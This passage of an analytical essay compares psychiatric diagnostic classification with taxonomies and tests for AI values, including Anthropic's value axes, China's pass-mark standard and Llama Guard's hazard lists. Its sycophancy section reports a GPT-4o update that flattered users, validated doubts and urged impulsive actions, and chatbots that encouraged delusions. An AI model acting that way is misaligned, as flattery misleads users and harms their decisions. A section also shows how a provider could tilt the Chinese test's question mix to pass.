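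Clinicians also have to decide whether each symptom is severe enough to count. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues reanalysed a large American drug trial whose patients had all met the criteria for major depression on the trial's own checklist. They used a different questionnaire, which rated each symptom from 0 to 3, and counted a symptom as present if it scored 2 or more. Only 2,496 of the 3,717 patients still qualified, so about a third lost the diagnosis because the questionnaire and cut-off had changed.

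The DSM tries to make such a mixed group more uniform by dividing it further. A doctor can add a label such as "melancholic" to a diagnosis of depression, which should pick out patients who are more alike, but Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found no evidence that it does. The melancholic label has its own checklist, so there are at least 10,999 ways to qualify for depression with melancholia. A regulator could easily make the same mistake by responding to complaints about a broad AI label with sub-labels that each have their own list of signs.

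### Scales in place of categories

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) is the most developed attempt to classify mental disorders without cutoffs. It groups symptoms and behaviours that tend to occur together and arranges them in levels. The lowest level has more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness. These combine into broader groups, then into six spectra, and finally into one general factor for what all mental disorders have in common. A patient gets a position on each scale, so a person with four symptoms of depression is placed close to a person with five.

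Scales should also improve agreement between raters. If two clinicians judge a patient slightly differently, their ratings on a scale will differ slightly, but near a threshold the same small difference puts the patient in two categories. McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025), in *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, report that HiTOP is more reliable and predicts more than traditional diagnoses. Some of them helped to build HiTOP, but they concede that neither it nor any other alternative to the DSM is yet "fit for purpose". According to *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification*, there is not yet conclusive evidence that patients do better when clinicians use HiTOP.

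Scales have come closest to official use in the diagnosis of personality disorders. DSM-IV listed ten personality disorders, each with a checklist. Any five or more of nine features qualified a patient for borderline personality disorder, so 256 different combinations led to the same diagnosis. Patients who met the criteria for one disorder often met those for others. The most common personality diagnosis in practice was "not otherwise specified", as *The role of identity in the DSM-5 classification of personality disorders* notes.

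For DSM-5, a working group proposed that clinicians first rate how badly a patient's sense of self and relationships are impaired, and then describe the patient using 25 traits in five groups that include detachment and disinhibition. The manual's Scientific Review Committee refused to adopt the model, according to *The Personality Inventory for DSM-5 Short Form (PID-5-SF)*. In December 2012 the APA's trustees voted to keep the ten personality disorder categories, a decision that *The role of identity* attributes to "political controversies". The old text stayed word for word in the main part of the manual, and the new model went into Section III, for ideas that need more study.

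Some clinicians feared that the new model would change who was diagnosed. Clark, Ro and colleagues (2024) compared the two models in *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence* and found about the same overall rate of personality disorder, in largely the same patients. In *Wherefrom and Whither PD?*, Clark (2025) thinks a version of the new model will probably move into the main text, though this is "far from guaranteed".

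WHO went further in the ICD-11 and replaced all the old personality disorder categories with a rating of mild, moderate or severe. Clinicians can add traits, and WHO kept one old category as an optional "borderline pattern". *ICD-11 Personality Disorders* reports that most clinicians seemed to like the proposal, although the field trials supported some of the traits better than others.

Both models still have a threshold for diagnosis. The DSM-5 alternative requires at least moderate impairment. In the ICD-11, the threshold falls between "personality difficulty", which is not a disorder, and mild personality disorder. Each of these levels has its own code, so WHO's severity scale is a short series of categories.

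### Why administrators want a yes or no

The APA committee planning the next DSM accepts that many symptoms vary by degree, but it wants to keep categories because "clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options". For example, a doctor must decide whether to prescribe a drug, and an insurer must decide whether to pay. In much of the world, health systems also tie their funding to ICD codes. The HiTOP team has therefore built a tool that matches its scales to those codes, so that clinicians who use the scales can still bill for their work.

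The committee is right about the decisions, but a yes-or-no decision doesn't require a yes-or-no description. A doctor can record blood pressure as a number, give advice about diet at one level and prescribe drugs at a higher one. A single DSM threshold has to serve for treatment, insurance, research and sick leave, although the consequences of a mistake differ in each. McGorry and colleagues complain that the present criteria exclude many people who would benefit from care. They also acknowledge that looser criteria can lead to overdiagnosis, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each purpose.

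The best argument for one fixed pass mark is that it limits officials' discretion. If a contract required 90%, an official could not quietly pass a favoured supplier at 88% and fail its rival at 89%, and both suppliers would know what to aim for. A profile with a dozen scales leaves officials much more discretion. A regulator may reasonably accept some loss of information in exchange for a rule that outsiders can check.

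### Four axes for Claude's values

Anthropic's researchers have tried to replace a long list of AI values with a few scales. For *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), they grouped similar values by hand, reducing the 3,307 in the earlier study of Claude to 339. Huang and colleagues had sorted the same 3,307 by computer into 266 groups, so even the length of the shorter list depends on who sorts it and how.

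The team then sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026. There were roughly 5,000 for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with 20 languages. Sonnet 4.6 read every conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent, so a reply with one kind word and a reply full of praise could both count as encouraging.

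Finally, the team used a statistical technique that looks for values that tend to appear together, and obtained four axes:

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Accommodation, adaptability | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. Brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
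| Candor vs. Execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimisation |

The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values, meaning how conversations differ in which values appeared, after the team adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. If the 339 values were uncorrelated and all varied equally, any four axes would capture only about 4/339, or 1.2%, so 15% is good evidence that Claude's values come in clusters. Some of the other 85% is probably labelling error, and the rest is real differences between conversations that four axes can't capture.

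The names of the axes can mislead too. The Decoder reports that warmth tended to go with less rigor, and deference with less caution, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution. An official who read that a model "leans toward execution" might conclude that it is less honest, which doesn't follow. *Modeling psychopathology in high-dimensional vector space* makes a related criticism of HiTOP, which shares some of the problems of categories because it also compresses many features into a few dimensions.

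### What a short profile would tell a buyer

A government buyer would care more about how models differ on average than about single conversations. Anthropic found consistent differences between models. Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and more deferential, and often affirmed users' ideas. Opus 4.7 was more cautious and went into more depth, often warning of risks users hadn't asked about. Opus 4.6 tended to get straight to the point.

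These differences are small. Anthropic measured them in standard deviations, a unit based on how much conversations differ from one another. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference, Opus 4.6 was 0.09 towards deference, and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. If the three groups of conversations are the same size, the choice of model accounts for (0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²)/3, or about 3%, of the variation along that axis. If the positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conversation with Opus 4.7 will be more cautious than one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ.

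An official register that listed Opus 4.7 as "cautious" and Sonnet 4.6 as "deferential" would describe the averages correctly but make two largely overlapping models look like opposites. Readers would also learn little about rare behaviour from the averages. A model that gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations could have the same four numbers as one that never did.

Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the profiles match what its staff and users say about the models. The Decoder reasonably objects that the company's own descriptions aren't an independent check, and that a Claude model did the labelling. A stronger test would ask people to guess which model they were talking to from its profile alone.

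### The same model in Hindi and Russian

Language made the most difference on the warmth and candor axes. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful. It expressed the most rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Dutch conversations leaned furthest towards candor and Indonesian ones towards execution. Anthropic gives the example that a user who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan may form a different view of its merits from a user who asks in Russian.

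The company doesn't know why this happens or how much of it is desirable. Its training data is uneven across languages, but speakers of different languages also have different ideas of good manners. The labeller might also classify the same behaviour differently in Hindi and in English. To check this, the team translated 800 conversations into eight languages, but it still can't rule out some bias.

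*GYROval* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. When eleven models took a test of cultural values in Russian, ten shifted slightly towards personal freedom, by an average of 0.029, and no shift remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. An earlier study by the same team had found that changing the language mattered more than changing the model. The team thinks the results differ because the earlier test used bare questions about attitudes, while the new one describes a situation first.

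The two findings conflict less than they seem to. English and Russian are at the same end of Anthropic's warmth axis, so we would expect little change from a switch to Russian. A test in Hindi or Arabic would be more informative. Until someone does one, an official profile based on English conversations should be treated as a profile of the model only in English.

### China's pass marks

The Chinese drafters chose pass marks instead of a profile. Their standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which is voluntary on paper, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The main numbers are these:

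| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | None given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's outputs | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
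| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

"Illegal or unhealthy" mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks, which leaves out the two about inaccurate and unhelpful answers. The 5% rule applies to a whole source. A provider may collect an online forum where 4% of posts break the rules and filter those posts out. If 6% do, the provider must give up the whole forum, including the 94% of posts that are acceptable.

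It makes sense to have both refusal marks. A model could avoid all 31 risks by refusing to answer anything, but it would then fail the mark in the last row of the table. The drafters give no reason for choosing 90%, though, and the mark treats every failure alike, so a model that promotes terrorism in 100 of 1,000 sampled answers passes, while one that insults an occupation in 101 fails.

The refusal test doesn't fully close this gap. Its question bank needs at least 500 questions, with at least 20 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. A model that answered all 20 questions on terrorism and refused the other 480 would pass with a refusal rate of 96%. This model would fail if each risk had its own minimum refusal rate.

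### How a model crosses the 90% line

Suppose two models give acceptable answers to 89% and 91% of all the questions a tester might ask. The first should fail and the second should pass. If the tester draws questions at random from a very large bank, the chance that each model passes depends on how many the tester draws:

| Questions sampled | The 89% model passes | The 91% model passes |
|---|---|---|
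| 100 | 45% of the time | 71% of the time |
| 1,000 | 17% | 88% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.1% | More than 99.9% |

At the Chinese minimum of 1,000, about one in six of the models that should fail gets through, and about one in eight of those that should pass does not. Providers have to pass both the human and the software check. If each check uses its own sample and makes no errors, the 89% model passes both only 3% of the time, but the 91% model now fails 23% of the time. (The smallest bank the standard allows has 2,000 questions. A sample of 1,000 covers half of it, so luck matters less, but a model that answers 89% of the bank acceptably still passes a single check about 9% of the time.)

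The choice of questions can matter more than luck. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions (850 + 280), and the provider can spread the remaining 870 however it likes.

Suppose a model answers acceptably 86% of the time on the 17 political and discrimination risks and 97% of the time on the other 14. If the provider puts all 870 spare questions into the first group, the bank has 1,720 questions from that group and 280 from the second, and the model scores (1,720 × 0.86 + 280 × 0.97)/2,000, or 87.5%. If it puts them into the second group, the split is 850 and 1,150, and the same model scores 92.3%. Both banks meet the minimums, and the provider hasn't changed the model or tuned it to the questions. It could raise the score further by writing easier questions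 on each risk.

Grading errors also change the score. If 92% of a model's answers are acceptable but the grader wrongly rejects 3% of those, the measured rate is 89.2% and the model fails.

The Chinese rule for outputs has the same flaw as Florida's IQ cutoff. It fails a model with 899 acceptable answers out of 1,000, although a repeat of the test could easily produce 905. Testing models that score between 88% and 92% on an extra sample would fix most of this with little extra work. It would not settle the mix of questions, because the authorities would have to set the share of each type themselves.

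### Whether officials will keep the score

Psychiatry's experience suggests that officials will record a verdict but not the score behind it. DSM-5 included scales for symptoms such as anxiety that occur in many disorders, but the APA put them in Section III, and the committee planning the next edition says readers often considered them optional. Clinicians recorded the diagnosis because the form had a field for it. If the same happens with AI, authorities that use a numerical test will record that a model passed, while its results on each risk, the margin of error and the mix of questions stay in the provider's files.

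This is an inference from medicine, and so far only the Chinese scheme offers evidence for it. Its output test ends in "compliant" or "non-compliant". The American contract clause has no pass mark, and the European Commission can respond by degrees by varying the size of a fine. The prediction fails if, by the end of 2028, any authority with a numerical test publishes separate results for each risk with margins of error, or bases its decisions on them. The Chinese authorities could do this without much new work, because providers must already cover each of the 31 risks with separate questions.

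## How categories multiply and widen

On 13 November 2017, two American heart organisations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults* reports an estimate by Paul Muntner and colleagues, based on a national survey from 2011 to 2014, that the new threshold raised the share of US adults with the condition from 31.9% to 45.6%. About one adult in seven was newly classified as having high blood pressure without any change in their health.

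A classification can also grow when its makers add new categories, or when people use a term more freely than its written definition allows. Haslam (2016), in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, calls the spread of a concept to new kinds of case horizontal and its spread to milder cases vertical. Critics of the DSM often call all of this "diagnostic inflation", but the evidence is much stronger for new categories than for a general loosening of old ones.

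### Counting the diagnoses in the DSM

The DSM contains far more diagnoses than it did in 1952, but the size of the increase depends on who counts:

| Edition | Published counts |
|---|---|
| DSM-I (1952) | 106 or 108 |
| DSM-II (1968) | 182 |
| DSM-III (1980) | 265 |
| DSM-III-R, a revision (1987) | 292 |
| DSM-IV (1994) and its text revision (2000) | 297, 354 or 365 |
| DSM-5 (2013) | 192 by a narrow method; about the same as DSM-IV by a broad one |

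Most of these figures come from *The DSM: mindful science or mindless power?*, which gives 354 diagnoses for DSM-IV (1994). Kawa and Giordano give 297, so DSM-IV added either 62 or five diagnoses to the previous 292. Ghaemi and Ruffalo attribute the 292 to DSM-III, but that figure is usually given for the 1987 revision. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* is the source for 106 and 365, and describes the increase as more than 300%, though it is 244%.

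The counts differ depending on whether they include subtypes and the many entries that are variants, such as depression caused by a medicine. *A close look at sociality in DSM criteria* counts 192 diagnoses in DSM-5, leaving out subtypes and disorders due to drugs or other illnesses. It includes the categories for patients who fit no other diagnosis, though some other researchers exclude those categories.

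The number of categories in a manual doesn't show whether it covers more patients, because some additions only describe known problems more precisely while others bring in new cases. Robert Spitzer and Mark Zimmerman argued that almost all the growth was of the first kind. DSM-5, for example, split one childhood diagnosis in two, separating children who struggle to form attachments from those who attach themselves to anyone. *Expansion of the Concept of Mental Disorder in the DSM–5* (Boysen and Ebersole, 2014) mentions an addition that did bring in new cases, mild neurocognitive disorder, which the APA included as a warning sign of later dementia.

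### Frances's case against DSM-5

Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the work on DSM-IV, is the best-known critic of DSM-5. He criticised the new edition for "diagnostic hyperinflation" and campaigned to "save normality" from it. The changes he opposed included new diagnoses for mild cognitive decline, binge eating and frequent temper outbursts in children. He thought the experts who revise the criteria worry too much about missing cases and too little about diagnosing healthy people.

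In a 2010 article in the Los Angeles Times, Frances wrote that his own edition, DSM-IV, had inadvertently contributed to false epidemics of attention deficit disorder, autism and childhood bipolar disorder. The bipolar case complicates his argument against new categories. Many psychiatrists thought their colleagues were wrongly giving that diagnosis to irritable children, and the APA created disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, the temper-outburst diagnosis Frances attacked, partly to stop this.

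Of the changes in DSM-5, the removal of the bereavement exclusion drew the most anger. Under DSM-IV, doctors were not supposed to diagnose major depression after the death of a loved one unless the symptoms lasted more than two months or were especially severe. A widow who has lost interest in everything, sleeps and eats badly, feels exhausted and can't concentrate may now qualify for the diagnosis after two weeks.

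*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) records that the panel on mood disorders considered the bereavement exclusion unjustified. DSM-IV made no such exception for people who had lost a job or a marriage. The panel could also have fixed this inconsistency by extending the exclusion to other losses, which would have narrowed the diagnosis. The better argument for removing the exclusion is that bereaved people can be dangerously depressed too, and the old rule gave doctors a reason to turn some of them away.

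DSM-5's general definition of mental disorder still excludes an "expectable or culturally approved response" to a death, so doctors have to judge whether a death has caused grief or depression. In 2022 the APA added prolonged grief disorder, for intense grief that lasts at least a year in adults. Within nine years, it had both loosened an old diagnosis that covers grief and created a new one.

### The evidence against a general loosening

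Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, tested whether each new edition of the DSM makes it easier to qualify for a diagnosis. They collected 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same people at the same time under two consecutive editions, so any difference in rates had to come from the criteria. If 10% of a group had a disorder under DSM-IV and 15% under DSM-5, the ratio of the new rate to the old was 1.5. A ratio below 1 meant that the criteria had become stricter.

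The average of 476 such ratios was 1.0. *Is psychiatry shrinking what's considered normal*, the two researchers' article in The Conversation explaining their results, gives 1.11 for DSM-III-R, 0.95 for DSM-IV and 1.01 for DSM-5. None of these differed reliably from 1. Their product is about 1.07, a 7% rise over 33 years that could easily be noise.

Particular disorders changed clearly in ways the average does not show. The criteria for ADHD and autism loosened in 1987, and those for generalised anxiety disorder and several eating disorders loosened in 2013. A similar number of disorders became harder to qualify for, including autism in 2013, though the autism result depends on which old diagnoses are compared with the new one. DSM-5 merged autism, Asperger's disorder and some others into one spectrum. Boysen and Ebersole cite a study in which 2.20% of children met the new criteria, against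 1.64% for the old autism and Asperger's diagnoses together. The new figure is lower than the old one only if the old total also includes children in a leftover category.

Boysen and Ebersole reached a less reassuring conclusion by comparing the criteria for 83 disorders in DSM-IV and DSM-5. They found that 36% of the disorders (about 30) had become more inclusive and 25% (about 21) less inclusive. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a gap this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The result of Boysen's earlier review of the editions from DSM-III to DSM-IV is harder to attribute to chance, because 63% of disorders had become more inclusive and only 16% less.

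The two methods can disagree because some wording changes affect the number of cases much more than others. In one study that Boysen and Ebersole cite, requiring both restlessness and muscle tension for generalised anxiety, instead of either one, cut the number of cases by 45%. Reducing the minimum duration from six months to three raised it by 18%. A reader who counted each change as one step would wrongly conclude that they cancelled out.

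Fabiano and Haslam's method is better for measuring the effect of the criteria, but it has limitations. Their average weights rare and common disorders equally. Some of the studies used hospital patients, who would mostly qualify for a diagnosis under any edition, whereas looser criteria matter most for people with mild symptoms who have never seen a psychiatrist. The researchers also applied the criteria as written, which clinicians often don't. Cooper's encyclopedia entry, *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM)*, describes a sample of children diagnosed with Asperger's, most of whom did not meet the DSM-IV criteria.

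Frances was therefore right that the criteria for some disorders have loosened and that new disorders keep appearing, but wrong if he meant that the whole manual keeps getting looser. When diagnoses of a condition rise sharply and its criteria have not changed, something else must explain the rise, such as greater awareness or doctors using the term loosely.

### Blood pressure and other ordinary diseases

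In 2003 an American panel created "prehypertension" as a warning category for blood pressure readings from 120/80 to 139/89, which had previously counted as normal or high-normal. In 2017 the upper part of that range became a disease, stage 1 hypertension. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) keeps the 2017 thresholds, under which 46.7% of American adults now have high blood pressure.

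The label widened far more than the treatment. Muntner and colleagues estimated that the share of adults advised to take medication rose by only 1.9 percentage points, from 34.3% to 36.2%. The share given the label rose by 13.7 points. The guideline kept a separate, stricter test for prescribing drugs, which limits the damage if the new label is too wide.

Whether the new stage 1 category of high blood pressure is too wide depends on what the label is for. *2017 ACC/AHA Blood Pressure Classification and Cardiovascular Disease in 15 Million Adults*, a study from South Korea, found that people in the stage 1 range had a higher risk of heart disease and stroke at every adult age, which gives the line some validity. But a higher risk can still be a low one, and most trials of blood pressure drugs enrolled older people or people at higher risk. An analysis in Healthed's *New blood pressure guidelines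 may make millions anxious that they’re at risk* estimates that 80% of the newly diagnosed are at low risk and will not benefit, 9% might benefit, and for the other 11% benefits and harms roughly balance.

Moynihan and colleagues looked for the same pattern across common, expensive conditions in the United States. They found 16 publications in which expert panels had recently changed a definition. Ten widened it, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. The panels widened definitions by creating a "pre-disease", lowering a threshold or adopting a more sensitive test. Six of the 15 panels briefly mentioned possible harms, but none assessed them rigorously. Most panel members also had financial ties to drug or device companies. The sample is small and covers conditions with large drug markets, where the pressure to widen is probably strongest.

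### Why lists grow more easily than they shrink

A panel hears much more about the cases its criteria miss than about the people they wrongly include. A family whose child narrowly misses a diagnosis can point to the criterion that excluded the child, while a healthy person with an unnecessary diagnosis may never find out, and may credit the treatment when they feel better. Boysen and Ebersole add that panel members are specialists, who gain a larger field if more patients count as having the disorder they specialize in.

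A new category also brings money, since insurers pay by diagnosis, and Cooper notes that schools may have to give extra help to children with certain diagnoses. Removing a category takes that help away from people who know what they have lost and will object, as will researchers whose grants and past studies depend on the category.

Panels can resist pressure to add categories. The DSM-5 rules required anyone proposing a new diagnosis to consider whether it would do more harm than good, and the APA turned down several, including hypersexual disorder and attenuated psychosis syndrome. It is much easier to reject a category before anyone depends on it than to remove it once thousands of patients have the diagnosis.

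### Sycophancy from 2022 to 2026

AI researchers have no manual to revise, so a term can change meaning with each new paper. Sycophancy, for example, started with a narrow definition. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave models a short biography of an invented user, followed by a multiple-choice question. A model was sycophantic if it gave the answer such a user would prefer.

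Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested four behaviours in free conversation. Assistants praised a text more when the user said they liked it, abandoned correct answers when the user asked if they were sure, leaned towards answers the user had suggested, and repeated the user's mistakes. In all four, the assistant still gave way to the user on a matter of opinion or fact.

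In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, within days because it made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI said the problem included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". A month later, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition of sycophancy based on protecting the user's self-image, which covers comforting language and accepting the user's framing of a problem.

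Suppose a user who has decided to leave a steady job to sell pottery asks a chatbot for a resignation letter, and it writes a cheerful one without comment. This is not sycophancy under the 2022 definition, and none of the four tests from 2023 would detect it, but it might well count under the broadest 2025 definition. The concept has spread to both milder cases and new kinds of cases.

Much of this widening was sensible. OpenAI admitted that its release process had included no specific test for sycophancy, and a test that checked only whether a model gave way on facts would have missed some of the worst behaviour. Other researchers have since divided the concept, as Spitzer and Zimmerman would have hoped. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that a model represents agreeing with users and praising them separately, and that an experimenter can reduce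 one without reducing the other.

Officials have adopted the loose sense of "sycophantic". In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of American states and territories wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked them to test for these before release. In its July 2026 study, however, Anthropic described models that offered encouragement and positive framing as "warm". The same cheerful response could therefore count as a fault in one scheme and a neutral trait in the other.

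These changes make it impossible to tell from published rates alone whether models have become more sycophantic since 2022. A researcher could apply Fabiano and Haslam's method by grading one set of stored conversations under the 2022, 2023 and 2025 definitions to see how much of the difference in published rates comes from the definitions.

### Two lists of AI risks

Llama Guard is a model that Meta released to screen what users ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply. Its list of hazards more than doubled in eight months:

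| Version | Categories | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, December 2023 | 6 | – |
| Llama Guard 2, April 2024 | 11 | Added privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice, among others; moved guns and drugs under broader headings for crime |
| Llama Guard 3, July 2024 | 14 | Added defamation, elections and abuse of code interpreters |
| Llama Guard 4, April 2025 | 14 | No new categories |

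Most of the growth came from adopting the categories of MLCommons, an industry group that builds tests. Some of the new categories split up old headings, but privacy and defamation were new topics. Guns and drugs no longer had their own headings, though a request for help with smuggling drugs still breaks the rules. Later in 2024, MLCommons reduced its own categories from 13 to 12 by moving elections under specialised advice.

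A list with a fixed number of headings can still grow if some of them are widened. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a top ten of risks in applications built on language models. Its 2025 edition added leaks of a system's hidden instructions and weaknesses in the databases that models search. To make room, OWASP dropped the headings for model theft and insecure plugins. It also replaced "Model Denial of Service" with the wider "Unbounded Consumption", which covers excessive bills as well as crashes. Readers will therefore have to compare definitions as well as count headings to tell whether an official list is growing.

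### Eight questions before changing a definition

*Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases* (Doust, Vandvik and colleagues, 2017) offers an eight-question checklist for panels that want to change a disease definition. A group of 13, including Frances, reduced 12 issues from the literature to these questions.

*A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset* (Sanders, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) applied the checklist to one change in DSM-5. Under DSM-IV, a patient with ADHD had to have had impairing symptoms before age seven. DSM-5 raised the age to 12 and no longer required the early symptoms to have caused impairment. The panel based its estimate of the effect on one study of 2,322 British twins, in which 66 children qualified under the old age limit and two more under the new one. That suggests a tiny increase, but the study did not test the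 effect of dropping the impairment requirement. Sanders and colleagues found no research on that effect, or on harm to the people who would newly qualify. Two of these researchers also helped to write the checklist and Moynihan's study, so these criticisms of medical panels come from overlapping groups.

The same questions work for AI. Suppose a regulator already fails models that give way to users on facts, and proposes to fail them for excessive emotional validation as well:

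| Question | Answer for the proposed AI category |
|---|---|
| What exactly changes? | The fault would include comforting or approving of a user more than the situation warrants, even if every statement is true |
| How many more cases will there be? | Unknown; possibly a large share of supportive conversations |
| What prompted the change? | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and reports of chatbots that encouraged delusions |
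| Does the new definition predict outcomes that matter? | To some extent, in short experiments |
| Do raters apply it consistently? | Doubtful; Anthropic's reviewers had trouble telling mild support from strong support |
| What is the added benefit? | Fewer users encouraged in bad decisions; nobody has measured how many |
| What is the added harm? | Colder replies to people in distress, and suppliers that fail for ordinary kindness; also unmeasured |
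| Is the balance positive? | Impossible to say yet |

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better. These findings are a good reason to study excessive validation, but not yet to suspend a supplier for it. Critics of dropping the bereavement exclusion objected that ordinary grief would be diagnosed as depression. A rule against excessive validation would likely do similar harm, since it might fail a model for comforting a recently widowed user who wants comfort.

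Regrading stored conversations would answer the questions about numbers and consistency, but those about benefit and harm need studies of users, which take longer.

### Whether official lists will grow after scandals

The history of medical classification suggests that official taxonomies of AI values will gain a category after each well-publicised failure and seldom lose one. This is an inference from incentives that look similar in the two fields. When a chatbot causes a scandal, people will ask why the official test didn't cover its behaviour, and hardly anyone will ask which old category could be dropped.

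So far the evidence is mixed. The American neutrality requirement followed a scandal. Trump's executive order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in pictures, as Google's Gemini did in February 2024. But the European code came out about ten weeks after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and sycophancy is not among the code's ten propensities. China's list had 31 risks in February 2024 and the same number in the April 2025 standard.

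Some lists have also shrunk. The first draft of the European code, in November 2024, had six main systemic risks, and the final version has four. It no longer includes large-scale discrimination among them, though discriminatory bias remains on the list of propensities. GSA removed the neutrality duty from its clause before the clause took effect. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities its safety framework tracks. The first two cuts happened during drafting, before any supplier or official depended on the category, and the third was a company's own decision. The prediction should therefore apply only to official lists already in force.

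A fair test should choose the AI failures before checking for new categories, so that no one can look for a scandal to match each category afterwards. Someone could record the ten most widely reported failures of 2026 and 2027, now or as they happen, and check the Chinese, American and European lists at the end of 2028. The prediction is wrong if those lists have added categories for fewer than half of the failures they didn't already cover, or if officials have removed at least half as many categories as they added. Merging two headings should not count as a removal if a model can still fail for giving the same answer.

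## Who decides what counts as a disorder or a bad value

The people who care most about whether a new category is approved usually stand to gain or lose by the decision. In medicine they have been companies that sell treatments, the professions that write the lists, governments, and organised patients or advocates. Critics call it capture when people with a stake in how a category is defined gain control of it. But people with a stake have also corrected serious mistakes, so outside pressure alone doesn't show that a category is wrong.

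### Drug company money and the DSM panels

The APA published nothing about the finances of the people who wrote DSM-IV, but it required those who worked on DSM-5 to file disclosure statements. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) used these statements to compare the two editions. On the task force that oversaw DSM-5, 69% of members had ties to the drug industry, up from 57% for DSM-IV. Ties were most common on panels for conditions that doctors treat first with drugs. Eight of the twelve members of the mood disorders panel had them, as did ten of the twelve on the psychotic disorders panel and all seven on the sleep disorders panel.

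The APA's rules let a panel member receive up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in drug company shares. Members did not have to state amounts or report unrestricted research grants. They could also list speaking fees as "honoraria" without disclosing that they belonged to a speakers' bureau, through which a company hires doctors to give talks about its product and often controls what they say. No member reported belonging to one to the APA, but Cosgrove and Krimsky found that 15% of the 141 panel members had disclosed in other publications that they served on a speakers' bureau or a company advisory board.

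For DSM-5-TR, the 2022 text revision, the APA collected disclosures again but did not publish them. *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, by Davis, Diianni, Cosgrove and colleagues, used Open Payments, a federal database of payments from drug and device makers to doctors. The database covered 92 of the 168 contributors. Of those 92, 55 received a total of $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019, according to The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual’s revision had pharma funding*.

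That total is a poor guide to what a typical contributor received. The 12 people who worked on movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million of it, including one who received $2.7 million. One doctor received just under $14. About 71% of the money was for research. The rest averages roughly $76,000 for each of the 55, but a few large payments probably account for much of it. Aaron Mitchell, an oncologist who studies such payments, suspects that many of the 55 got no more than a free meal.

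The APA replied that the chairs and the steering committee, who reviewed every proposed change, could not take more than $5,000 from industry. According to The Hospitalist, the APA also said that a standing committee read everyone's disclosures, that text by contributors with a flagged interest got a second review, and that the APA deleted anything that might give a product a commercial advantage. These rules are sensible, but outsiders can't check how well they worked. Bernard Lo, a medical ethicist, called the failure to publish the disclosures unacceptable and noted that the APA's own journals routinely publish such disclosures.

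Conflicts of interest are common outside the DSM too. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest* cites a review of 37 studies in which 45% of 14,764 guideline authors had at least one conflict, with a range from 6% to 100%.

### Whether the money changed the diagnoses

Nobody has shown that industry payments influenced DSM-5. Cosgrove says the payments don't point to wrongdoing, but worries about unconscious bias. William Narrow, who was research director for DSM-5 and followed all its work groups, saw no decision made to benefit industry. Cosgrove answers that nobody can tell without transcripts or published reasons for the decisions.

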